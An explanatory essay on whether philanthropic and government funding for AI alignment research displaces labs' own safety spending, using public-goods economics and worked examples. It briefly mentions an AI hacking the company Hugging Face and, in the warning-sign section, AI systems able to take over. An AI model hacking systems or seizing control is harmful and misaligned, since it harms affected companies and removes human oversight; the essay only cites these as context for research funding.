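# Does outside funding for AI alignment research crowd out the labs' own spending?

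## What crowding out would mean for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it is done at labs, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Philanthropies and governments also fund alignment research. When a foundation pays for research that a lab needs, the lab may then spend less of its own money on alignment, the same amount, or more. Economists call it *crowding out* when outside money causes private spending to fall, and *crowding in* when it causes private spending to rise. They have studied both for decades among charities and in company research. How much alignment research a funder's dollar adds depends on how the lab responds.

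### Labs, outside funders and a partly public good

Safety research has been moving from universities to AI companies, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found that the three labs named above published 80 papers on "safe AI development", a category somewhat wider than alignment, between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty dealt with either better ways to train models on human feedback or mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can follow. None dealt with risks from interactions between several AI systems.

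Outside money comes from philanthropies, government safety institutes and government grant programmes. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the largest of these philanthropies by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The best-known institute is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models, does alignment research and funds others to do it. The UK government launched the institute's grant fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, with backing that *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put at over £15 million. The first round eventually awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

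Outside money and lab money are not always easy to separate. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, which Anthropic and Microsoft also back. That contribution is lab spending even though independent researchers receive it, so adding the fund's total to the labs' budgets would count it twice. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to make safety grants, is even harder to classify.

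A lab might let others pay for alignment research because published findings are partly a public good, meaning a good that many can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who didn't pay. If a university group publishes a method for detecting deception in a language model, every lab can use it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, applied this reasoning to data that makes models safer. It argued that each developer has an incentive to free-ride by letting another collect the data, though this depends on how customers respond to safety.

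That caveat is large because labs also earn a private return on alignment work, meaning benefits that go only to the lab that does it. Delaney and colleagues point to reputation, regulatory compliance, and more useful models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful. Labs never publish some results, because a method that makes a model both safer and more capable is worth keeping from competitors.

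Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier's safety training benefits all of them, and it recovers some of that benefit through the access fees it negotiates with each. Because the fees do not capture the whole gain, the supplier may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. A lab's share of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe is presumably smaller still. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives similar reasons to suspect an undersupply of exploratory safety research, whose costs come upfront and whose results spill over to others.

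The undersupply of alignment research is a reason to fund it, but it doesn't show that a gift would increase total spending. A lab that already spends less than would be best for society can still cut its spending when someone else pays. But if a lab would never have funded a topic, it has no spending on that topic to cut.

### The crowd-out rate

Let ΔO be the extra outside money and ΔL the change in the lab's own alignment spending that this money causes. The crowd-out rate is

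*c* = −ΔL / ΔO

Total research money then changes by ΔO + ΔL, which equals (1 − *c*) × ΔO. Each outside dollar adds (1 − *c*) dollars to the total. Suppose outsiders add $20 million and a lab responds by cutting $6 million from what it had planned to spend. Then *c* is 6/20, or 0.3, and the total rises by $14 million. With the same $20 million, other responses give:

| Crowd-out rate | Change in lab spending | Change in total |
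|---|---|---|
| 1 (full crowding out) | −$20m | $0 |
| 0.3 | −$6m | +$14m |
| 0 (none) | $0 | +$20m |
| −0.25 (crowding in) | +$5m | +$25m |

The formula allows *c* to exceed 1. A grant could prompt a lab to drop a programme that cost more than the grant.

The rate of crowding out also depends on whose spending ΔL includes. Every lab can use a public result, so five labs might each cut their spending by $2 million in response to the same $20 million of outside work. Measured at any single lab, the rate would be 0.1, but across the industry it would be 0.5.

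A funder usually cares about additionality, the amount of research that would not exist without the grant. This depends on more than the crowd-out rate, *c*. If another philanthropy would have paid for the same project anyway, both *c* and additionality can be zero. When a new institute and a lab bid for the same engineers, the lab may have to raise salaries to keep its team, which increases its alignment spending and makes *c* negative without producing any extra research.

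### Four forms of outside money

A grant to a lab goes into the same accounts as the lab's own money. If a foundation gives $20 million to a lab's alignment team and the team's budget ends up only $14 million higher than the lab had planned, the lab has withdrawn $6 million of its own funding. Restricting the grant to alignment would not prevent this, since the lab can comply and still move its own money elsewhere.

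A grant to an independent group can crowd out a lab's spending only if the lab learns of the results, can use them, and would otherwise have been willing to pay for something similar. Alignment Project grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover fields such as computational complexity theory and game theory, where it is not obvious that a lab had plans of its own.

Government research complicates the question further, because a body like UK AISI also employs researchers and tests models. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. It may run tests that a lab would otherwise have run, but it may also find faults that the lab then has to spend money fixing.

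Grants for training people fund little research at first, and any effect on labs comes later, through hiring. In January 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 (about $1 million) for a programme that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that labs pay for established researchers and do not focus on teaching newcomers, so such grants enlarge the field beyond what industry would fund. ARM Fund is a funder arguing for its own kind of giving, but the claim is plausible. Even if it is right, labs could respond to a larger supply of recruits either by hiring more of them or by saving on recruitment.

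### How lab spending could move

Outside funding could affect a lab's budget in four ways. Through *substitution*, it produces results that the lab would have paid for, so the lab gains less from doing more itself. *Competition for staff* leads labs to hire fewer people or pay more for each, because outside employers draw on the same small pool of specialists. *Complementarity* works against substitution, because an outside finding makes the lab's own further work more valuable, as when a theoretical method needs tests on a frontier model that only the lab can run. Outside research can also *change the pressure* on a lab by exposing a problem to customers and regulators, or by removing one before they notice it.

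A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, makes the most direct argument for substitution. In its simplified model, a lab funds safety until the last dollar spent there brings the same commercial benefit as the last dollar spent on making models more capable. If outsiders supply some of the commercially useful safety work, the lab's next safety dollar brings less benefit, so the lab shifts money to capabilities until the two benefits match again. In the terms used above, *c* is close to 1 for such work, but much lower for work that mainly guards against existential risk and does little for a lab's commercial interests. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar distinction between highly theoretical research, which plausibly would not happen otherwise, and empirical research, where the added effect is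 smaller.

Both arguments rest on a simple picture of how labs behave, and neither uses spending data. The equilibrium model also assumes that outside work substitutes for the lab's own. If an outside method instead makes the lab's next dollar more productive, the same reasoning implies that the lab would spend more. According to the essay, funders have made many bad decisions, but neglect of this dynamic probably hasn't played a very large role so far. The essay suggests that this may be partly because, until recently, labs had little commercial reason to do work relevant to existential risk.

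OpenAI's announcement suggests that outside funding and lab spending are closer to complements. It says labs are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. If that division of labour holds, outside money funds work on which labs were already spending little. But a lab that expects outsiders to cover theory also has a reason not to build its own theory team, so outside funding could still crowd out lab spending over a longer period.

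### Why budgets before and after a grant do not reveal the rate

The change in lab spending in the formula is the difference between what a lab spends in a year with the outside money and what it would spend that same year without it. Only one of these amounts can be observed. Suppose a lab spent $50 million on alignment last year and planned to spend $80 million this year, but cut its plan to $74 million after outsiders added $20 million. An observer who compares the two years sees lab spending rise by $24 million and infers strong crowding in, with a *c* of −1.2. The true rate is 0.3, because the outside money reduced the lab's spending by $6 million.

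This error is likely when outside funding and lab spending are both growing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety, broadly defined, was roughly $400 million in 2025 and is expected to reach $1 billion in 2026. If labs expand their own work over the same period, because revenue is up or an incident has alarmed them, the two series will rise together whatever the value of *c*.

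Comparing research topics instead of years has a different problem, because funders choose their topics with the labs in mind. Delaney and colleagues advise them to, since a funder who ignores what labs are likely to do may duplicate it. They name multi-agent safety, safety by design and "model organisms" of misalignment (small, deliberately built examples of bad behaviour) as areas that may progress slowly without outside support. If funders follow this advice, outside money will be plentiful where lab work is scarce. That pattern looks like crowding out, but it would appear even if no lab had changed its spending plans.

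Asking whether a particular project would have happened anyway is also too narrow. The equilibrium essay makes this point about counterfactual reasoning in general. Even if a lab never planned the funded project, it may cut something else because the project exists.

### Relabelling

Even a perfect forecast of what a lab would have spent is of limited use if the lab changes what it counts as "safety." Suppose the lab with the $80 million plan cuts $6 million of alignment research and starts counting $6 million of ordinary product testing as safety work. It still reports $80 million, so the measured crowd-out rate is zero.

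This need not involve deceit. Delaney and colleagues observe that no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research, and reinforcement learning from human feedback could honestly go under either heading. Closer monitoring would not easily settle the matter either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety research, capability research and serving customers as competing uses of the same computing power. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or serves users, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

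Published measures can also miss some safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported. The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the share does not directly measure total effort, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If a lab moved from compute-heavy experiments to work that relies more on people, its share could fall even if it made no cuts. Totals for the whole field can leave work out too. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only research aimed at risks from advanced AI, such as existential ones, and a broader definition would give a larger sum.

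### Evidence near and far from the labs

No published study appears to have measured *c* for a lab, so the evidence is indirect. Economic theory describes when each result should occur. It starts with the neutrality theorem, in which shifting money among contributors to a public good leaves the total supply unchanged. Other models let outside research change how much a lab gains from its own research. Theory can identify which facts about labs matter, but it doesn't establish those facts.

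Controlled experiments isolate cause and effect well, but their subjects are individuals dividing small sums. Studies of charity accounts cover donors and fundraisers. None of these people sell a product that the public good improves. Research on how companies respond to public research money is closer to the labs' situation, because it studies firms with private returns. The best of these studies use natural experiments, in which funding changes for reasons unrelated to the recipients' own plans. This helps show what the firms would have spent otherwise. But most of these firms are in other industries, and the research they fund is research they expect to profit from.

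Data on hiring, pay and training are evidence about only one way outside funding could affect labs, which is competition for staff. Data on alignment budgets, joint projects and the terms of funders' grants tell us more about the labs' own actions. They show what labs did after outside money arrived, but seldom what the labs would have done without it.

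## The theory in which outside money replaces lab money

The neutrality theorem began as a result about private giving. Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* that when several people voluntarily fund one public good, redistributing income among them leaves its total supply unchanged. Earlier writers had assumed otherwise, because people differ in how much of an extra dollar they would give. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalised the result in *On the private provision of public goods* and worked out when it stops holding. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in their *Guest editor's introduction* to a journal issue about that paper, listed among its surprises that a government which taxes givers to fund the good crowds out their gifts completely.

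### The contribution game

Each of *n* people divides an income *w*ᵢ between private consumption *x*ᵢ and a contribution *g*ᵢ to the public good. The total supply *G* is the sum of the contributions. Person *i* cares about *x*ᵢ and *G*, but not about who paid for *G*. Everyone chooses at the same time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of contributions such that nobody would gain by changing only their own. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that, under weak assumptions, this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

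*Governmental Provision of Public Goods Need Not Crowd Out Private Provision* (Kondo and Glazer, 2016) illustrates neutrality with a public television station. A thousand viewers each give it $300, so it receives $300,000. The government then taxes each viewer an extra $100 and gives the money to the station. If the viewers kept giving $300, the station would have $400,000 and each viewer would have $100 less for everything else. But their original gifts showed that they preferred a $300,000 station and the extra $100. Each can return to that outcome by cutting their gift to $200, which leaves the station with $300,000 again.

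The general proof takes only a few lines. Write *G*₋ᵢ for what everyone except person *i* gives. The budget constraint is *x*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ, and adding *G*₋ᵢ to both sides gives

*x*ᵢ + *G* = *w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ

Person *i* therefore chooses as if other people's gifts were part of *i*'s own income, except that *i* cannot spend those gifts on private consumption. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) calls the sum *w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ "full income". Suppose that a person with more full income wants more of both the private and the public good. Then for each contributor, only one full income, *F*ᵢ(*G*), is consistent with any given total *G*, so *w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*G*).

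Now add these equations up over all *n* people, assuming that all of them contribute. Each gift appears in the *G*₋ᵢ of everyone but the giver, so the *G*₋ᵢ terms add up to (*n* − 1)*G*. With *W* for the contributors' combined income,

*W* + (*n* − 1)*G* = Σ*F*ᵢ(*G*)

Individual incomes have dropped out, so *G* depends only on *W*. Private consumption equals *F*ᵢ(*G*) − *G*, so it doesn't change either. Someone who loses $100 of income must therefore give exactly $100 less. This is close to the proof in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), a review of the literature that followed. Warr's original proof also works by adding up budget constraints. Neither proof requires people to have the same tastes.

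The result holds only if everyone who gains or loses income was already contributing, and if nobody loses more than they were giving. A person who gives nothing has no gift to cut when taxed, and a person who gives $50 can offset only the first $50 of a $100 tax. The same limits apply when a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the public good. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, found that donors then cut their giving by exactly a dollar for each dollar transferred, a crowd-out rate of 1, until their giving reaches zero.

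### Money from people who do not contribute

The largest outside funders of alignment research do not get their money by taxing labs. Coefficient Giving spends philanthropists' money, and UK AISI spends general tax revenue, to which AI companies contribute very little. Their grants leave the labs' own budgets intact, just as a stranger's gift to a television station leaves its other donors with as much money as before.

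Let *O* be such a gift. It counts in every contributor's *G*₋ᵢ, and the summed equation becomes

*W* + *O* + (*n* − 1)*G* = Σ*F*ᵢ(*G*)

*O* and *W* enter in the same way. A dollar given to the public good therefore has the same effect on its supply as a dollar of extra income for the contributors. Cornes and Hartley derived a formula for the effect of extra income, and the equation shows that it covers an outside gift too. If *a*ᵢ is the share of an extra dollar of full income that contributor *i* would put into the good, then each outside dollar raises the total by

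1 / (1 + Σ(1/*a*ᵢ − 1))

With a single contributor, each outside dollar raises total spending on the good by *a*, the share of an extra dollar of income that the contributor would put into it. If that share is half, the contributor treats a stranger's $1 gift to the good as $1 of income, wants the total to rise by 50 cents, and so gives 50 cents less.

Crowding out is greater when there are several contributors, because each of them cuts its own giving in response to the outside money, taking the others' cuts into account. If there are five contributors, all with *a* = 0.5, the formula gives 1/6, so an outside dollar adds about 17 cents to the total. Each contributor gives about 17 cents less, for a crowd-out rate of 0.83. For any one contributor, everyone else's money has risen by the outside dollar minus the other four cuts, or about 33 cents, and the contributor wants the total to rise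 by half of that, which is 17 cents. With ten contributors an outside dollar adds 9 cents, and with a hundred it adds 1 cent.

A low *a* makes crowding out worse. Someone who would put only 2 cents of an extra dollar into a cause responds to a stranger's gift mostly by giving less and spending the money on other things. Cornes and Hartley show that for each outside dollar, the total always rises by less than the lowest *a* among the contributors. A single contributor with *a* = 0.05 therefore keeps the gain below 5 cents on the dollar, however generous the others are.

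### Replacing the household with a lab

All of this relies on an income effect. The outside gift makes contributors better off, and they spend part of the gain on the public good. A company that can raise money as needed will fund a project if it returns more than it costs, however rich the company is, so being better off gives it no reason to spend more.

Lecture notes from a graduate course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, show what this does to the crowd-out rate. Take a single contributor, and let *v*″ measure how fast the value of private spending tails off as that spending grows. Let *w*″ measure the same thing for the public good. If the contributor pays a share *s* of the outside money through taxes, then

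*c* = (*s* *v*″ + *w*″) / (*v*″ + *w*″)

When the contributor pays the full amount, *s* is 1 and so is *c*, as Warr found. When someone else pays, *s* is 0 and *c* is normally below 1. But for a company that values every dollar of profit equally, *v*″ is 0 and *c* is 1 whoever pays, so the distinction between taxed and untaxed money, which is important for households, doesn't matter.

In a simple example, a lab gains $20√*G* million when a total of $*G* million is spent on usable alignment research, whoever does the research. The lab chooses its own spending, $*g* million, to maximise 20√*G* − *g*. An extra dollar of research gains the lab 10/√*G* dollars, which equals its cost when *G* is 100. With no outside money, the lab therefore spends $100 million.

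If outsiders spend 40, the lab still wants a total of 100, so it spends 60, which is 40 less than it would have spent alone. If outsiders spend 150, another dollar of research is worth only 82 cents to the lab, so the lab spends nothing and the total is 150. The first 100 of outside money only replaced lab money, and the other 50 added to the total. The crowd-out rate is 0.67 over the whole 150, but it is 1 for small changes in outside money below 100 and 0 for small changes above 100.

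Adding a second lab that gains 16√*G* does not change the total. On its own, the second lab would spend 64, but the first already provides 100, so the second spends nothing. A gift of 40 again cuts the first lab's spending to 60. The total stays at 100, although the two labs together would do best with 324. Faias and colleagues report a similar pattern among households, citing Andreoni's 1988 finding that only the richest contribute when there are many potential contributors.

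The assumption that a lab can always raise more money matters too. Suppose instead that the first lab has a fixed 200 to divide between alignment and making its models more capable, and that capability spending of *K* is worth 20√*K*. It spends 100 on each. When outsiders add 40 of alignment research, the lab moves only 20 to capabilities, because each extra dollar there is worth less than the one before. It still spends 80 on alignment, so *c* is 0.5. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on equilibrium effects described this kind of shift and implied a rate close to 1 for commercially useful safety work. That rate holds only if the return on capability spending stays roughly level as more money goes in, which may be true of a lab whose capability spending is much larger than even a large safety budget.

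### Private returns and warm glow

In the example so far, the lab gains as much from a stranger's research as from its own. A private return changes this, since doing the work also builds the lab's own skills. Suppose that the return is worth 50 ln(*g*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is still the lab's own spending. The lab now maximises

20√(*g* + *O*) + 50 ln(*g*) − *g*

and keeps spending until 10/√(*g* + *O*) + 50/*g* equals 1. With no outside money, it spends about 187. When outsiders spend 40, it spends about 165, a fall of roughly 21 before rounding, so the crowd-out rate is about 0.53. The table sets the two versions side by side, in millions of dollars.

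| Outside money | Lab spending, no private return | Total | Lab spending, with private return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 187 | 187 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 165 | 205 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 126 | 276 |

Outside research lowers the value of adding to the shared stock of results, but it doesn't change the value of the lab's own experience. As the lab cuts its spending, the private return on its next dollar rises, so it stops cutting well before the cuts match the outside funding.

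The rate of 0.53 comes from the numbers in the example and is not an estimate for any real lab. With 10 in place of the 50, a gift of 40 gives a rate of 0.79, and with 200 the rate is 0.32. The logarithm also guarantees that the lab never stops spending altogether, since it makes the first few dollars very valuable. The direction of the effect does carry over, though: the more a lab gains from doing the work itself, the less of its spending outside money displaces.

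Economists reached the same idea by studying charity. Field studies repeatedly found much less crowding out than the pure model predicted. In 1989 James Andreoni proposed that donors also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, and called this mixture of motives impure altruism. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), he showed that crowding out is incomplete with these motives, because people are not indifferent between their own gifts and someone else's. Neutrality also fails, because moving income from less altruistic to more altruistic people raises total donations.

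Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, set out how the two motives combine. When strangers give one more dollar, a pure altruist wants the total to rise by *a*, the income effect, and so gives 1 − *a* less. An impure altruist also wants to keep the warm glow of giving, which raises the desired total by a further *b*, so the cut is only 1 − *a* − *b*. For someone who gives purely for the glow, *a* + *b* is 1 and there is no cut. A profit-seeking lab has an *a* of zero, so its crowd-out rate is 1 − *b*, and only the private return can keep that rate below 1. In the worked example, *b* averages 0.47 over the gift of 40.

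Their analysis also predicts that crowding out weakens as other people give more, as it does in the lab example. The average crowd-out rate falls from 0.53 for a gift of 40 to 0.41 for a gift of 150, and at 150 one further outside dollar displaces only about 26 cents of the lab's spending. By then outsiders have supplied most of what the lab wanted from the shared stock, and the lab spends mainly for its private return. If real labs are like this, a rate measured while outside money was scarce would overstate crowding out once outside money became plentiful.

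The analogy between a donor's warm glow and a lab's private return is imperfect, because warm glow comes from handing over money, while much of a lab's return comes from doing the research. A lab that pays into an outside fund, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project, may gain in reputation but learns less than it would by running the experiments. Its donations could therefore be easier to crowd out than its in-house research. Also, not every private benefit protects a lab's spending from being crowded out. A lab may get most of the available good publicity from one safety paper, and then have little private reason to pay for a second.

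Neither version of the lab model can produce crowding in, because outside work never makes the lab's own next dollar more valuable. That would require a different kind of model, in which outside work and lab spending are complements.

### Bernheim's objection

Economists doubted that the pure model described people well before anyone applied it to companies. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, extended the logic of neutrality without disputing it and argued that it led to "untenable implications".

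Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, restate the argument simply. A government announces a tax on earnings and spends all the proceeds on the public good. People then decide how much to work, and then how much to give. A person who pays $500 in tax can give $500 less and end up with the same private consumption and the same public good as before. If everyone else does this, it is each person's best choice, so nobody has a reason to work less, even though economists normally expect a tax on earnings to discourage work.

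Bernheim did not find this credible and blamed the premise that people care about their own gifts only for what they add to the total. The theory predicted far too much neutrality, so economists needed to look again at why people give. Andreoni later added that, in a large economy, the pure model predicts that the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero, even though many people give to organisations such as National Public Radio or the American Red Cross.

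Andreoni and Bergstrom accepted the reasoning but thought it applied only narrowly. The result fails once anyone's tax exceeds what that person would have given. In a large economy, voluntary giving falls far short of the efficient amount, so a government that wanted an adequate supply would pass that limit almost immediately. The outcome also depends on the order of moves. They describe another game in which the government subsidises each gift and divides the bill among taxpayers in fixed shares. In that game, a higher subsidy always raises the supply, which is relevant to matching grants.

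Their reply shows that policy can be effective even under the pure model. It doesn't show that the model describes people's motives correctly, which Bernheim disputed. The pure model also still predicts heavy crowding out from ordinary unmatched grants, the kind that most alignment funders make.

In the pure model, labs too care only about the total, so the lab that valued alignment results most would pay for all of them and its rivals would wait. Yet several labs publish safety research, and Delaney and colleagues found most of it concentrated in two areas. Those areas are broad, and the labs' work within them may differ, but spending by several rivals in the same areas is easier to explain if each gains from doing the research itself. That is a reason to prefer the version with a private return, in which the crowd-out rate is below 1, though it doesn't show how far below.

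### How well the assumptions fit labs

The contributors in these models know what everyone else is spending. Labs know roughly what the largest outside funders spend, but they know little about what rival labs plan to spend. They must also guess what a grant will produce, perhaps years before any results appear.

A wrong guess about outside research can even reduce the total. In the example without a private return, suppose a lab expects 40 of outside research and cuts its spending to 60, but only 25 arrives. The total is then 85, less than if no outsider had promised anything. Barbieri and Malueg, two economists who study contribution games, observe that economists understand the case of full information well but know less about other cases. Faias and colleagues cite work from 1994 that found that neutrality can still hold, under some conditions, when people do not know each other's incomes.

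The assumption that a dollar buys the same amount of research whoever spends it is harder to defend. Cornes and Hartley show that neutrality fails when contributors' costs differ, because moving income from a high-cost contributor to a low-cost one raises the supply. When outsiders' costs differ from the lab's, the crowd-out rate no longer measures what funders care about, which is how much research their money adds. Suppose that an outside dollar buys only half as much usable research as a lab dollar, perhaps because outsiders cannot run experiments on the newest models. In the example without a private return, outside spending of 40 then buys as much research as 20 of lab spending, and the lab cuts its budget from 100 to 80. The crowd-out rate is only 0.5, even though the total amount of usable research has not changed. If outsiders were instead twice as efficient as the lab, their 40 would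 replace 80 of lab spending. The crowd-out rate would be 2, and the amount of research would still be the same.

Alignment research also consists of several public goods, and Warr's proof does not extend directly to more than one. Faias and colleagues describe later work by Cornes and Itaya, who found that neutrality can still hold if some contributors link the goods by giving to more than one. Suppose one person gives only to good A, another only to good B, and a third to both. If income moves from the first to the second, the third gives more to A and less to B, and both totals stay the same. Labs may form such links, since a large lab can fund several kinds of alignment research. But this result applies to income moved between contributors, not to a gift for one topic. If a lab values theory and interpretability separately, and can raise money for both, outside grants for theory displace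 only its theory spending.

The models also assume that a lab can use outside results without extra work. Published papers may be free to read, but someone at the lab has to understand the method, rebuild it and check that it works on a much larger model. Kondo and Glazer point out that people can use a public good but don't have to. In their model, enjoying the good takes time, so government provision funded by a tax on labour can raise total spending on it, because people work less and have more time to enjoy it. The tax effect has no obvious counterpart at a lab, but lab researchers also need time to use outside work. A lab whose researchers are too busy to adopt an outside method gets little from it and has little reason to cut its own programme. If using the method requires new work in-house, outside research may even raise lab spending.

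Finally, outside money can't displace spending by a lab that would have spent nothing anyway, but a lab's current budget is poor evidence of what it would spend without outside money. In the example without a private return, a lab spends nothing on alignment when outsiders spend 150, but would spend 100 if they left. An observer who saw only the lab's current budget might wrongly conclude that the lab had never been interested and that the outside money was filling a gap.

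## Theories in which outside research changes a lab's own incentives

A lab spends more on alignment when outside research raises the value of the next dollar it would spend there, and less when outside research lowers that value. Useful research can have either effect. If an outside group completely solved a problem, every lab would benefit and none would then spend anything on it, while a partial solution that each lab had to adapt might lead all of them to spend money on the problem.

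To put this formally, let *V* be what a lab gains from alignment research when it spends *g* and outsiders spend *O*. The lab keeps spending until its last dollar returns exactly a dollar. Write *V*gg for the change in that return as the lab itself spends more, and *V*gO for the change as outsiders spend more. For small amounts of outside money,

*c* = *V*gO / *V*gg

The return on each additional dollar of the lab's own spending falls as the lab spends more, so *V*gg is negative. *c* is positive (crowding out) if outside spending also lowers that return, and negative (crowding in) if outside spending raises it. In the simplest lab model, where the lab gains equally from anyone's research, an outside dollar lowers the return as much as a lab dollar does, so *c* is 1.

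### An example of crowding in

The version of the lab model with a private return valued that return at 50 ln(*g*), whatever outsiders did. Suppose instead that each $1 million of outside research makes the lab's own experience 1% more valuable. The lab now maximises

20√(*g* + *O*) + 50(1 + 0.01*O*) ln(*g*) − *g*

With no outside money, the lab spends about $187 million, as before. When outsiders spend $40 million, the 50 becomes 70 and the lab spends about $199 million, which is about 30 cents more for each outside dollar.

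Outside research still adds to the shared stock of results in this version, which by itself would lead the lab to cut its spending by $21 million. Crowding in occurs only because the gain in private return is large enough to outweigh that. With outside money held at $40 million, different strengths of the effect give:

| Rise in private return per $1m of outside money | Lab spending | Total | Crowd-out rate |
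|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $165m | $205m | 0.53 |
| 0.5% | $182m | $222m | 0.11 |
| 1% | $199m | $239m | −0.30 |
| 2% | $230m | $270m | −1.08 |

The effect of outside research on the lab's own spending changes from negative to positive at a little over 0.6%. Below that, the lab spends less than it would have alone, even though outside research makes its own experience more valuable.

Outside research can increase a lab's own spending because many outside results need in-house work before the lab can use them. For example, if an outside team publishes a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity, a lab with no interpretability researchers has a new reason to hire some.

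Free tools that make researchers more productive have a less certain effect on a lab's own spending. Suppose a testing tool doubles the research that a dollar buys. In the simplest lab model, with no outside money, the lab would double its spending from $100 million to $200 million, because there is plenty of valuable research left to do. If the lab's gain were logarithmic in the amount of research, it would spend the same and get twice the research. If it only wanted to pass a fixed set of tests before releasing a model, it would halve its budget.

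### The argument from commercial incentives

In the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay on equilibrium effects, labs pay for safety because it protects their brand and averts lawsuits and regulation. The essay assumes that outside work mostly substitutes for the labs' own safety work, so a lab that balances the commercial returns on safety and capabilities responds by moving money to capabilities.

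The essay applies this argument to people as well as grants. Someone who joins a lab to train models not to take harmful actions adds roughly nothing, because the lab would have paid for that work anyway. If an equally able replacement would have cost more, the lab also saves money, which it will probably use to race faster. Published outside research has the same effect more widely, because it saves money for every lab that uses it.

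The author allows exceptions beyond existential-risk work with little commercial value. A researcher who cares about the outcome may do better work than the lab would otherwise get, and may stop the lab from hiding problems instead of fixing them. Some labs may also spend more on existential safety than their commercial interests require. And if a lab is really working for the good of humanity, saving it money is a benefit.

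*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the exception for commercially unrewarding work. It finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Many of the harms that worry alignment funders fit that description. But which work is unrewarding can change. The essay's author thinks that commercial incentives for safety have grown since an AI hacked the company Hugging Face, and may grow further. Labs may now be willing to fund research they would have ignored a few years ago, in which case grants for that research crowd out more of the labs' own spending than they used to.

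The argument also depends on how labs make decisions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who do not weigh the last dollar spent on safety against the last dollar spent on capabilities. In one case, a lab bargains with employees who could threaten to quit, and it will give up no more than a fixed total amount for safety measures. A better outside technique then lets the employees obtain more safety while the lab gives up the same amount. If what the lab gives up is mostly money, its spending stays the same and *c* is 0.

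In another case, a lab under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff adopts whatever measures satisfy them. Outside research then displaces lab spending only if it satisfies the same people. A published theorem won't satisfy a regulator who wants each lab to test its own models, however much it contributes to safety. Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation to arise, so a single crowd-out rate probably won't describe all of a lab's safety work.

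### The warning-sign loop

The essay's second argument would apply even to outside research that displaced nothing at first. Warning signs, such as an AI system causing a visible accident, raise concern among companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety effort, partly through regulation. That effort prevents further warnings, and concern fades. The essay compares this to a thermostat that keeps safety effort at whatever level seems adequate to the warnings people see, which may be far below what is needed. Outside research that prevents warnings therefore also prevents the effort they would have prompted.

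The author says the loop is slow and jerky, and that a rich enough charitable sector could push effort above the level where it would otherwise settle. The loop also has little bearing on ambitious, long-shot alignment research or on ways to verify a treaty, since neither changes the number of warnings much. It stops working once AI systems could take over, because a failure would then bring a takeover instead of a warning.

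A numerical example shows how the loop can produce partial rather than full crowding out. Suppose each $10 million of safety effort prevents one warning a year, and each warning leads labs to spend $10 million. Outsiders then add $20 million. If labs kept their spending the same, there would be two fewer warnings. But fewer warnings lead labs to spend less, so some of the warnings return. In equilibrium, there is one fewer warning, labs spend $10 million less, and total effort is $10 million higher, which makes the crowd-out rate 0.5.

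In general, if *m* is the lab spending that each warning prompts and *b* is the number of warnings that each dollar of effort prevents, then

*c* = *mb* / (1 + *mb*)

This value of *c* is always below 1. If each warning led labs to spend $90 million instead of $10 million, *c* would be 0.9. It would reach 1 only if labs kept raising their effort for as long as warnings exceeded the number they tolerate, as a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm. Labs that react to an accident and then lose interest would behave very differently.

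Outside research can also increase labs' spending by producing warnings. When an institute tests a model and publishes a dangerous failure, concern grows, which by the same reasoning leads labs to spend more. The essay also describes such demonstrations as useful for raising awareness of risk. Its argument therefore implies that outside research crowds out lab spending when it quietly prevents accidents and crowds it in when it exposes problems.

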